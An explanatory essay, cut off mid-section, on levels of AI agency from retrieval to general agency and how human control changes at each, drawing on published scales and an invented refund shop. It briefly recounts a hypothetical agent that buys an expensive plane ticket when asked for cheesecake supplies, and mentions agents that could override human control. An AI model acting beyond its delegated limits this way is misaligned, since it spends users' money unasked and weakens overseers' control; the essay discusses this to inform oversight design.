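# Levels of AI agency, from retrieval to general agency, and how human control changes at each

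## What an AI agent is, and what it means for a person to control a system

An AI agent is a system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal over several steps, adjusting to what it observes along the way. For example, an agent told to fix a bug might edit the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. Many AI systems do less. A search engine finds existing documents, and a spam filter labels messages. A chatbot writes text, and a person decides what to do with it.

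These differences fit on a scale of five levels: retrieval, classification, generation, restricted agency (taking actions within set limits) and general agency (pursuing open-ended goals across most domains). At the lowest level, a person reads what the system finds and does everything else. Towards the top, the system acts, and the person only sets limits or policy, watches, and stops the system if necessary. The scale combines several published ones, but no published standard appears to use exactly these five names. Researchers also disagree on what the word "agent" covers, so it helps to define some terms first.

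### Models, systems and tool calls

A model is the component that turns an input into an output, such as a large language model, which receives text and produces more text. A system is the model plus everything around it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of an agent that runs on a language model: written instructions, memory, tools, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls on what the agent may see or change, and logs of what it did. A company that buys access to someone else's model can rarely change the model itself, but it can change most of the other parts.

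A tool call is a model's request to run a program, such as a search or a payment. The model produces only the request, and other software runs the program and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This separation matters for control because a company can block the request or ask a person to approve it before the program runs.

### Three definitions of an agent

Russell and Norvig (1995) give the broadest well-known definition of an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook. They define an agent as anything that an observer can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. By this definition, the square-root function on a pocket calculator is an agent, with keystrokes as its perceptions and the displayed number as its action. Their other examples include a program that sorts satellite images into categories and an English tutor that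 reads typed words and prints corrections. Thermostats, chatbots and coding agents also meet the definition, and Roli's version of the book's teaching slides lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig accepted this breadth because they wanted "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a line between agents and other programs. They objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to act in ways that affect what it senses later. The agenda counts as the system's own even if a designer built it in. A payroll program is not an agent under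 this definition, because its output does not normally change its later input, and it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A thermostat is an agent, since the heat it switches on changes the temperature it reads next. Franklin and Graesser accepted that result in order to have a definition.

A plain chatbot is hard to classify under the definition in "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (Franklin and Graesser, 1996). The definition excludes anything that needs someone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output, and a chatbot needs both. But a chatbot's reply affects the next message it receives, while a payroll program's output doesn't normally affect its later input. Franklin and Graesser argued that a spell checker that comes with a word processor is typically not an agent, but that one that watches a person type and corrects on the fly might well be. By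 that standard, a chatbot that sits idle until someone writes to it is probably not an agent. A coding agent easily qualifies because it edits a file, runs the tests, reads a failure that its own edit caused, and edits again.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, treats agency as a matter of degree. It defines agentic systems as ones whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. How agentic a system is depends on how hard and varied its goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it copes with surprises, and how far it can work without human intervention. A thermostat does well only on the last, since it can hold a set temperature for months without help. A chatbot can handle a wide range of requests but completes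 few of them in the world by itself. Shavit and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could finish only a limited range of real-world tasks, and that no clear line separated it from an agent. A system that writes code, runs it, assesses the results and makes edits works more independently than a chatbot and usually adapts better to surprises.

People have tried for thirty years to define "AI agent", but Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the term still lacks a standard definition. They compare the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI stresses the result, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic stresses the process, in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. The confusion causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which people were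 unsure what an agent could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over from it.

The definition at the start, a system that chooses and acts over several steps and adjusts to what it observes, is a reasonable compromise for questions of control. It keeps Franklin and Graesser's feedback between acting and sensing, and adds the requirement that the system choose among actions. A thermostat barely qualifies, if at all, because it follows one fixed rule. Classifiers and chatbots that only answer do not qualify. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise exclude image recognisers and protein-structure predictors, which take no action beyond predicting and categorising.

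Agency is the degree to which a system can pursue goals by its own actions. Chai and Railton divide it into seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, estimating the value of the available options, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. They prefer to compare systems' profiles across these capacities rather than rank them on a single scale. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust level has some agency, though its profile is modest.

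Autonomy is a narrower term, meaning how far a system operates without a person's direction or approval. Russell and Norvig used the word differently, for behaviour that comes from a system's own experience instead of its built-in knowledge. A system can be autonomous in one sense but not the other. Suppose a clockmaker knew that a clock's owner would fly to Australia on a certain date and built in a mechanism to reset the hands that day. Nobody would be directing the clock when it reset, but Russell and Norvig would deny it autonomy and credit the designer with the intelligence. A person who wants to know how much control they have over a system needs the first sense.

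### Five questions about control

Franklin and Graesser noticed that "agent" has two ordinary meanings: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. The second involves a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare this with the law, where company directors act for shareholders and attorneys for clients. The principal is rarely the only party with influence over an AI system. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who builds the model, the deployer who builds and runs the system on top of it, and the user who gives it a particular goal. The deployer chooses the tools and writes the standing instructions before the user types anything.

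Control depends on who sets the goal, who decides how to pursue it, who acts, who checks, and who can stop the system. A person may fill all five roles, or only one or two.

People mostly still set the goal. In Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi, the passenger names a destination, and the car works out the route and the manoeuvres. The car also has to make decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult anyone. Chai and Railton say explicitly that human control shrinks because the passenger gives up nearly all the deciding. This loss of control is hard to avoid, since a taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every turn.

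Deciding on an action is separate from carrying it out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that only recommends trades with one that executes market transactions worth millions. Both could rely on the same analysis, but they differ in efficacy, the researchers' term for how much a system can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters. They call an environment "mediated" when a system can affect the world only through people who interpret its output and carry it out. On their scale from 0 to 5, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools has an efficacy of 2, because people have to carry out whatever it suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets a 3, because it can also operate software directly. The scores are two researchers' judgements of models that are now old, and they present the scale as a rough guide. Still, the comparison illustrates how tools can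 let a model affect the world without a person carrying out its output.

A person can check an agent's action before, during or after it happens. Shavit and colleagues recommend approval in advance for decisions too important to get wrong, such as a large and irreversible payment, and a log for actions that someone can undo later. Approval is a weak check if the approver doesn't understand the action. A person who has to approve many actions quickly cannot think about each one and ends up approving them without scrutiny. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so organisations have to choose which points a person will check.

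Stopping a system is often harder than it sounds. A user might shut down an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people after it has sent two of the invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that may never take place. Shavit and colleagues use this case to argue that an agent should prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a message telling the invitees that the arrangement is off. They add that the user should be able to shut down any agents the original one has launched, and that the deployer and the data centre operator should also be able to stop the original agent, in case the user can't or won't.

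Another of their hypothetical cases shows how the five answers can combine badly. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user set the goal, and the agent decided and acted. Nobody checked until it was too late for a refund, so the power to stop the agent didn't help. A more reliable model might have prevented the purchase, and so might a deployer who required approval for spending, a user who never delegated purchases, or an airline that required a human's consent.

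### In, on and out of the loop

The most common vocabulary for human control is older and cruder. It describes a human as in, on or out of "the loop", the process that leads to a decision. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The three-way version became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. Under definitions that Human Rights Watch published in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does so without any human input or interaction.

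The terms match the five questions fairly well. A person in the loop decides on, or at least approves, each action before it takes effect. A person on the loop lets the system decide and act, but checks what it does and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody checks or intervenes while the system runs, although somebody still built it, set its goal and switched it on.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks his department should drop the vocabulary. His main complaint is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop is driving the car, including steering and switching the cruise control on and off, the driver is in it. If the loop is keeping speed and distance, the same driver in the same car is only on it. Official terms are also confusing. Human Rights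 Watch and IHRC (2013), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, pointed out that the US directive on autonomous weapons used "autonomous weapon system" for those with human supervision as well as those without.

DiNapoli also objects that the vocabulary sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading counts as in the loop just as much as someone who investigates each case. He writes about military targeting and proposes replacing the vocabulary with a standard of "meaningful human control", but the cruise-control example shows that the problem is general. For ordinary purposes, it seems manageable as long as one names the decision before describing the person's role in it. A customer who reads "An employee reads each case and approves every payment before it goes out" learns who checks, what they check and when, which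 "A human is in the loop" leaves out.

### The five levels

| Level | What the system outputs | Who acts on it | Where the person's control sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A ranked list of items that already exist | The person who searched | The query |
| Classification | A label or score for a case | Staff, or software that follows a rule people set | The label and the threshold (the score at which the rule applies) |
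| Generation | New text, images or code | The person who uses the draft | Review before use |
| Restricted agency | Actions within limits on tools, scope, spending or time | The system | Limits and supervision |
| General agency | Actions towards open-ended goals, with subgoals and methods of the system's own choosing | The system | Policy and the power to stop |

The rows describe typical arrangements, and the level does not measure danger. If software automatically freezes every account that a classifier scores above a threshold, no person acts on the individual label, but the classifier is still not an agent. Products also mix levels, as when a coding agent searches the documentation before it edits a file. Borderline systems need explicit tests. A system capable of operating at a high level may have permission to operate only at a lower one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that a single model's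 profile can vary enormously with its tools and surroundings, so it makes more sense to assign a level to a system in a particular use than to a model.

An invented case lets us compare the levels on the same work. A shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, 400 of them fraudulent.

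## The tests that separate one level from the next

The shop could hand those requests to one of five systems. The first finds similar past cases, the second scores each request for fraud, the third drafts replies, the fourth pays refunds up to a set limit, and the fifth runs the whole returns operation. The levels are harder to tell apart in practice than in this list because a single program may score a request, write to the customer and send the money. Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed, and some of the newer tests are partly based on their scales.

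### Scales from older automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranks ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. It concerns remote-controlled underwater vehicles, but the ranking also works for refunds. At level 1, staff decide everything. The computer offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if someone approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards, it acts before telling anyone. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores people.

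The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for control. If the staff go home for the weekend, a level 5 system leaves about 670 refund requests until Monday, while a level 6 system acts on all of them because nobody is there to object. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people find out afterwards, so the scale mixes the authority to decide with information about the decision. It also leaves out how hard the decision is, so a thermostat, which switches the heating on and reports only to someone who looks at the display, would be at about level 8.

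Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a shop handling refund requests might let software collect the order history and estimate the chance of fraud, leave the decision to staff, and have software transfer the money. They thought the choice of what to automate was important because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An employee who used to judge refund requests now judges a computer's estimates of fraud.

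The four stages match part of the five-level scale. Retrieval is mostly acquiring information, though a search engine also analyses documents when it ranks them. Classification is mostly analysis, since a fraud score condenses the evidence about a case, but classification comes close to selecting a decision if the labels are "pay" and "refuse". Agents go through all four stages repeatedly, including carrying out actions. A program that went through the stages once, paid a refund and stopped would not meet the definition of an agent.

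Generation has no obvious place among the stages. A draft reply to an angry customer is not acquired information, an estimate about the case, or a choice between options supplied by someone else. The closest match is producing the options, which comes before selecting one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment on a dynamic control task, treated these as separate jobs. When people and the computer produced options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. Automating the selection reduced people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but raised performance only slightly. Writing letters is a very different task, so these results may not apply to chatbots. Still, the experiment is a good reason to ask separately who drafts and who chooses. If the shop sends a letter exactly as the system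 wrote it, the draft is also the finished product, and the system has carried out most of the action too.

Such stages also may not predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The stages seem more useful for listing what the software does than for predicting how well people will supervise it.

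Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) six-level scale of driving automation. At Level 0, the driver does everything, and at Level 1, the car has one automated aid, such as cruise control. At Level 2, several automated functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specific conditions, and a Level 5 car never needs one.

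Unlike the older scales, the SAE scale accounts for the conditions under which a system works. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive itself. The boundary between restricted and general agency is partly similar, since a general agent would also have to cope with unfamiliar conditions. But a Level 5 car that could drive on any road in the world would still not be a general agent, because it could only drive.

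### Who controls the program's next step

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts software built on AI models into five levels, adapted from an earlier scale by Roucher and colleagues. The test is how much the model determines the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run. The refund examples in the table are invented.

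| Mitchell and colleagues' term | What the model determines | Refund example | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the flow | The model writes a reply, and the program displays it | The whole flow | Nothing |
| Router | Which ready-made path runs | The model sends a request to "pay" or "staff review" | How each function works | When it runs |
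| Tool call | How a function runs | The model calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount | What functions the system performs | How it performs them |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with what | The model checks the order, asks for a photo, pays, and confirms that the payment arrived | What functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | The model writes and runs a program that connects to a new payment service | Nothing | Everything |

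The most important boundary on the five-level scale is the one below the multi-step agent. A router or a single tool call leads to an ending that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas in a multi-step agent the model also decides whether to stop. A programmer can tell which is the case by reading the code, without any theory of intelligence or intention.

The tool-call row is slightly confusing because Mitchell and colleagues write that people control what functions the system performs, but in their sample code the model picks both the tool and its inputs. Presumably people still decide which tools are available and when the program calls one. If so, the main difference from a multi-step agent is that the model makes one choice instead of a series.

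Errors can accumulate over a series of choices. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an inaccurate model may select the wrong tool in a single call, whereas in a multi-step agent one error can lead to others. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete a 20-step task without an error only about two times in three. A good agent will catch some of its mistakes, which is one reason observing the results matters.

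The sample code for the top row covers more agents than the definition does. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they argue that nobody should build one because it could override human control. Their sample code, however, only creates some code and executes it. Many coding agents do that inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code away from other systems. These agents fit the sample code but not the definition, and on the five-level scale they have restricted agency as long as the sandbox works. Writing code also isn't enough for general agency, since an agent might write excellent code but use it only for a narrow task such as formatting spreadsheets.

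Control flow can't separate the three lowest levels of the five-level scale. A search engine, a fraud score and a chatbot are all simple processors if the program only displays the result. The fraud score becomes a router once the program uses it to choose which path to run, even though the model hasn't changed. Control flow also doesn't indicate the stakes. A router that can freeze someone's bank account deserves more care than a multi-step agent that sorts holiday photos.

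### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. On the autonomy scale, which they adapted from SAE's levels of driving automation, a system at 0 can act only as its principal dictates. At 1, it can do a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else. At 2, it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At 3, it does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, like a refund agent that refers large claims to staff. At 4, it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at 5 it needs no oversight in any circumstances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider 5 a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it reliably does what people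 want.

They score efficacy with a matrix.

| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated (people carry out the output) | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A constrained system can take few actions, or its actions have small, local and temporary effects. An intermediate system can make substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one approaches full control. Apart from the top row, each step down or to the right adds one point. A robot with minor effects in the physical world therefore gets the same score as a program with complete control of a simulated world.

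The shop's refund agent doesn't fit any column of the matrix. In a mediated environment, a person has to carry out the agent's output, but this agent pays customers itself through a bank's software. The other columns don't fit either, because it handles no physical objects and the money is real. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had a similar problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which only partly fits the mediated column. They acknowledge that the weights may need adjusting and that the matrix could account for speed, scale and reversibility. Reversibility seems especially important for software, because a shop can cancel a pending payment but can't undo the disclosure of a private email.

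Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest one way to measure the impact side of efficacy more precisely. It is empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. Let A be the action or sequence of actions an agent takes, and let S be what its sensors report afterwards. Starting from a given situation, the agent's empowerment is

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].

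Here p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a, p(s|a) is the probability of observing s after that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of observing s. The sum runs over all pairs of actions and observations. I(A; S) is the mutual information between action and later observation, which measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. Because empowerment is the maximum over p(a), it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

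Suppose an agent has four buttons, and each lights a different lamp. It can reliably produce four distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, only three results remain, and its empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. If all four light the same lamp, it is 0. Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. An agent with two buttons and two lamps has 1 bit if the buttons always work, but only about 0.53 bits if each lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time.

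Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe empowerment as a value between 0 and 1, and count a system as constrained below 0.33, intermediate from there to 0.67, and comprehensive above that. But the four-button agent has 2 bits, so these cut-offs make sense only after dividing by some maximum, and the choice of maximum affects the result. Bits also don't measure importance. A program that can set any of 1,024 wallpaper colours has 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only pay or refuse a million-dollar claim has 1. Empowerment also leaves out effects that never reach the agent's own sensors. If an agent sends a defamatory email and never sees the consequences, they don't count towards its empowerment. So empowerment can't replace a judgement about which environments matter.

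Goal complexity is how much planning a system's goals require. At level 1, the system pursues a single goal directly. At level 2, it still pursues a single goal, but needs a more complex sequence of actions to reach it. At level 3, it breaks a complex goal into subgoals. At level 4, it has to balance and order many subgoals, some of them difficult. At level 5, it can also set its own goals without limit and interpret vague instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples range from switching off a light to choosing an interest rate for a national economy. They suggest the length of the plan, relative to how long people need for comparable tasks, as a rough measure of goal complexity.

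Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do. The scale builds on Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* and runs from one specific task (1) and a family of similar tasks (2) to several different domains (3), most human cognitive domains (4) and all of them (5). A program that plays only chess would be at 1. Generality is separate from goal complexity. The chess program may plan many moves ahead, and a translation program may work in a hundred languages without planning anything.

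The profiles from 2025 are worked examples that apply the scales to four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
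| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT on every measure, so it's safe to call Claude more agentic. Claude is harder to compare with a Waymo car, which operates more independently and can do more physical damage but can only drive. Ranking the two requires deciding how much weight to give generality relative to autonomy.

On the five-level scale, ChatGPT-3.5 belongs at generation and the other three at restricted agency. AlphaGo qualifies because it chooses moves over many turns, in response to its opponent and aimed at winning. Systems at the same level can carry very different risks, since a car at this level can kill someone while AlphaGo can at worst lose a game of Go.

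### Four questions and some hard cases

These tests can be reduced to four questions. The answers may change when someone adds a tool or removes an approval step.

1. Does the system choose actions towards a goal over several steps, using what it observes along the way? If yes, skip question 2.
2. What does it put out? If it finds existing items, it is at retrieval. If it assigns a label or score, it is at classification. If it produces new text, images or code, it is at generation. Then skip question 3.
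3. Can it pursue open-ended goals across most domains, choosing its own subgoals and methods? If yes, it has general agency. If its job, tools, spending or time are limited, it has restricted agency.
4. At any level, what happens if the output is wrong and nobody looks?

Question 1 combines Mitchell and colleagues' multi-step agent with Franklin and Graesser's feedback requirement. Question 3 relies on goal complexity and generality. Question 4 is about efficacy. Its answer doesn't change the level, but the question is included because a person deciding how closely to supervise a system needs to know more than its level.

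A spam filter that deletes messages makes one decision about each message and doesn't act on what happens next, so the answer to question 1 is no. It assigns a label, which puts it at the classification level. If a shop's filter mislabels a customer's complaint, the complaint disappears and nobody at the shop knows. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the filter is a router, one step from the bottom. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it is at level 8 or higher, because it acts without asking and reports nothing unless someone looks for a log. Both placements are reasonable, because the model has a small part in the program and people have very little say in each deletion. If the filter instead moved messages to a junk folder for 30 days, it would still be a classifier, but users could recover their mail.

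A recommender, such as the part of a video site that suggests what to watch, can fall on either side of question 1. Many recommenders predict how likely someone is to click on each video and show the videos with the highest scores. This kind of recommender is retrieval with a classifier inside it, even if the predictions change after every click. Another kind plays videos automatically and picks each one for its effect on what the person will watch later, to maximise viewing time over a month. It is a narrow agent because it chooses actions over many steps, observes the responses and adjusts to them. The two might look identical on the screen, so telling them apart requires knowing what the designers trained the system to maximise, and over what period.

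A chatbot that searches the web could be at generation or restricted agency. If the program runs one search for every question and gives the results to the model, the model doesn't control the search, and the system is at generation with retrieval added. If the model decides whether to make a single search, it determines a little of the control flow but still takes only one step. If it reads the results, notices a gap, writes a better query and repeats this until it has enough, it meets the definition of an agent. Because such an agent only reads web pages, its efficacy is low, and it needs less supervision than one that spends money. Question 4 still applies, because a search query can reveal private details to the company that runs the search engine.

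The thermostat is hard to classify. It follows one fixed rule and has nothing to choose, so the answer to question 1 is no. Question 2 hardly suits it either. One could call it a very simple classifier with an automatic consequence, because it labels a room "too cold" and a fixed rule then starts the heating, but the answer matters little.

The five-level scale doesn't require agents to start work without a prompt, though one might object that a real agent should. A system that could run an entire company on request would have general agency even if it sat idle until somebody asked. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes a test for self-started activity, which removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. None of the three task agents in the comparison passed, because all their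 activity between tasks came from schedules that users had set up. The only system that passed was built by Presgraves, who was also the only rater, so this is weak evidence about the systems.

### Whether one ladder is enough

The order of the questions reveals a weakness of the five-level scale. Retrieval, classification and generation are kinds of output, while restricted and general agency are kinds of delegated action, and it isn't clear why they belong on a single scale. A classifier doesn't have more agency than a search engine just because it produces a label instead of a list, and both can be part of the same agent. Treating output and delegated action as separate dimensions gives a grid.

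| Output | A person acts on it | A fixed rule acts on it | The system uses it to choose its next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing items | Search engine | Music player that plays the top result | Research agent that reads results and searches again |
| A label or score | Fraud score on an employee's screen | Spam filter that deletes | Driverless car that identifies a pedestrian and brakes |
| New content | Draft reply | Automatic reply to every email | Coding agent that writes, tests and rewrites |

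The three lower levels of the ladder describe the left-hand column and the two upper levels describe the right-hand one, but no level describes the middle column. This is a serious omission because people may have little involvement in the cases there, even though the systems are simple. Classification can leave people with less control than generation does. For example, the shop's staff would probably read a draft letter before sending it but never see a request that a fraud score rejects automatically.

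The order of the lower three levels is better understood as a typical progression in what people delegate than as a description of how agents work. People first hand over searching for material, then judging cases, then drafting, and finally acting, though an organisation can skip steps or take them in a different order. The order also has some technical justification, because a language model produces a tool call the same way it produces other text, which makes generation a building block for many agents. But AlphaGo and driverless cars act without writing anything for a person to read.

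In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues argue against single hierarchies more generally. They accept that such scales have helped people discuss how to divide work between humans and machines, but they object mainly that each level combines characteristics that can vary independently. The car industry has had to invent terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because of regulatory uncertainty around the definition of Level 3. A British minister told Parliament that the SAE levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards", although some US states have used them in legislation. The same level number can also mean different things in different industries. A car at Level 3 on one scale relies on a human to take over, while a ship at Level 3 on a maritime scale does not.

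Porter and colleagues also worry that people misuse the levels. A manufacturer could describe a system as "just" Level 1 or 2 to imply that it's low-risk, even if it works in a rapidly changing environment. Marketing can also make a system's level sound higher than it is. Porter and colleagues cite research in which the name "Autopilot", for a system at SAE Level 2, gave people an unjustified impression of safety. The five-level scale is open to similar misuse, since a program that automatically stops people's benefits can accurately be called "only a classifier".

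Their alternative is to rate a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plot the scores on a chart. Two dimensions concern the system's design: how little of its behaviour people specified explicitly, and how well it adapts to uncertainty and change. Two cover the range and complexity of its tasks. Another two cover the variety of its surroundings and how quickly they change. The last two are its independence from human intervention and from constant human monitoring.

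Separating intervention from monitoring improves on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's single scale for autonomy. A driver supervising a car at SAE Level 2 may have to watch the road constantly but rarely touch the wheel. The shop's refund agent may instead run unmonitored while staff decide every large claim. The two systems need different kinds of control, and a single autonomy score can hide that difference. Porter and colleagues also object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ignore how much physical environments differ. A robot that is safe in a quiet warehouse might not be safe in a crowded street, though both are physical environments.

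More dimensions make a description more accurate but harder to use. Eight dimensions with six scores each allow 1,679,616 combinations, compared with 1,296 for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four. The York group deliberately gives no dimension priority, so its chart can't rank two systems unless one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. Anyone deciding which system needs the most supervision still has to choose how to weight the dimensions.

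Researchers have not agreed on the dimensions either. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around five: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and the ability to keep memory, context and intent consistent over time. They include adaptation, as the York group does, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework has no separate scale for it. Feng and colleagues instead grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer.

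The case against a single hierarchy seems right for certifying a system, comparing risks or writing a law, because a level leaves out too much. The hierarchy is more defensible as an explanation of how a person's job usually changes, from writing a query to setting a threshold, reviewing a draft, setting limits and finally setting policy. Anyone who applies it to a particular system should also say who or what acts on the output. For example, "a classifier whose label automatically blocks a refund" includes the effect on the customer, which "classification" omits.

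## Retrieval, where the system finds and a person acts

A customer writes to the shop that a glass vase arrived in pieces. The employee who opens the request doesn't know the rule for broken glass, so she searches the shop's policies and reads the results. The search software only finds and ranks existing documents. She decides what to do, but she can only use the documents she sees.

### How a search engine ranks documents

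Much of the work happens before anyone searches. The software splits every document into words, drops very common ones such as "after", and reduces the rest to a basic form, so that "items" becomes "item". It then builds an index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. A web search engine has to collect the pages first, usually by following links from one to the next.

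When the employee types "refund damaged item", the software processes her query the same way and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers with one place for each word in the index. In the simplest version, each number is how often the word occurs. Every document has a vector too, and a common way to score a document is its cosine similarity to the query:

cos(q, d) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

Here qᵢ and dᵢ are the numbers for word i in the query and the document. Shared words increase the numerator, and the denominator corrects for length, so a long document doesn't score higher just because it contains more words. If these numbers are word counts, the score runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

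Suppose the shop has three policies. Policy A, "Refund damaged items after photo", has four words, not counting "after", and three of them are in the query. Its score is 3 / (√3 × √4), or about 0.87.

| Policy | Words shared with the query | Score from word counts | Score with rare words weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund damaged items after photo | refund, damaged, item | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| B. Refund unopened items within 30 days | refund, item | 0.52 | 0.13 |
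| C. Broken glassware: money back immediately | None | 0 | 0 |

The last column multiplies each count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. "Damaged" appears in one policy and "refund" in two, so "damaged" gets more weight. This widens the gap between A and B, but C still ranks last even though it is the only policy written for broken glass.

Many newer search engines reduce this problem with embeddings. A model trained on large amounts of text turns each query and document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If the query's embedding were (0.8, 0.6) and policy C's were (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity would be 0.96, even with no words in common. Real embeddings are much longer. Embeddings also cause errors, since a policy that allows refunds and one that forbids them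 may get similar embeddings because both are about refunds.

Finally, the software sorts the documents by score and displays the top ones, usually as titles with short extracts. Web search engines also use other evidence, such as which pages link to which, and their developers tune the ranking on examples that people have labelled. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) mentions a 168-page document in which Google tells its assessors how to evaluate results. A desktop screen typically shows six or seven results before scrolling, and few users go further, so most don't see a page in 15th place.

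### What the searcher controls

The employee sets the goal, words the query, reads and judges the sources, and acts. She can stop at any time by closing the window, without leaving anything half done. The operator, who runs the search engine, decides which documents go into the index and how to rank them. At the shop, the operator might be a colleague who could fix the problem by adding the word "damaged" to policy C. On the web, the operator is a company whose ranking formula users can't inspect.

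Epstein and Li (2024) point out in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* that search algorithms always filter and order content, and customise it for the user. They argue that all search results are therefore biased in some sense, and that this bias makes them useful. Someone looking for dog food wants the engine to favour some brands over others.

Errors at this level are usually wrong or missing documents. A wrong document is easy to catch and does no harm until the employee acts on it. If the search returns policy B for the broken vase, she can read it and see that it covers unopened items.

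A missing document is harder to notice. The employee might read policy A, ask the customer for a photo, and never learn that policy C made the photo unnecessary. She could find policy C by searching for "broken glass" or browsing the full list of policies, but she would need some reason to suspect it existed.

### Experiments on ranking order

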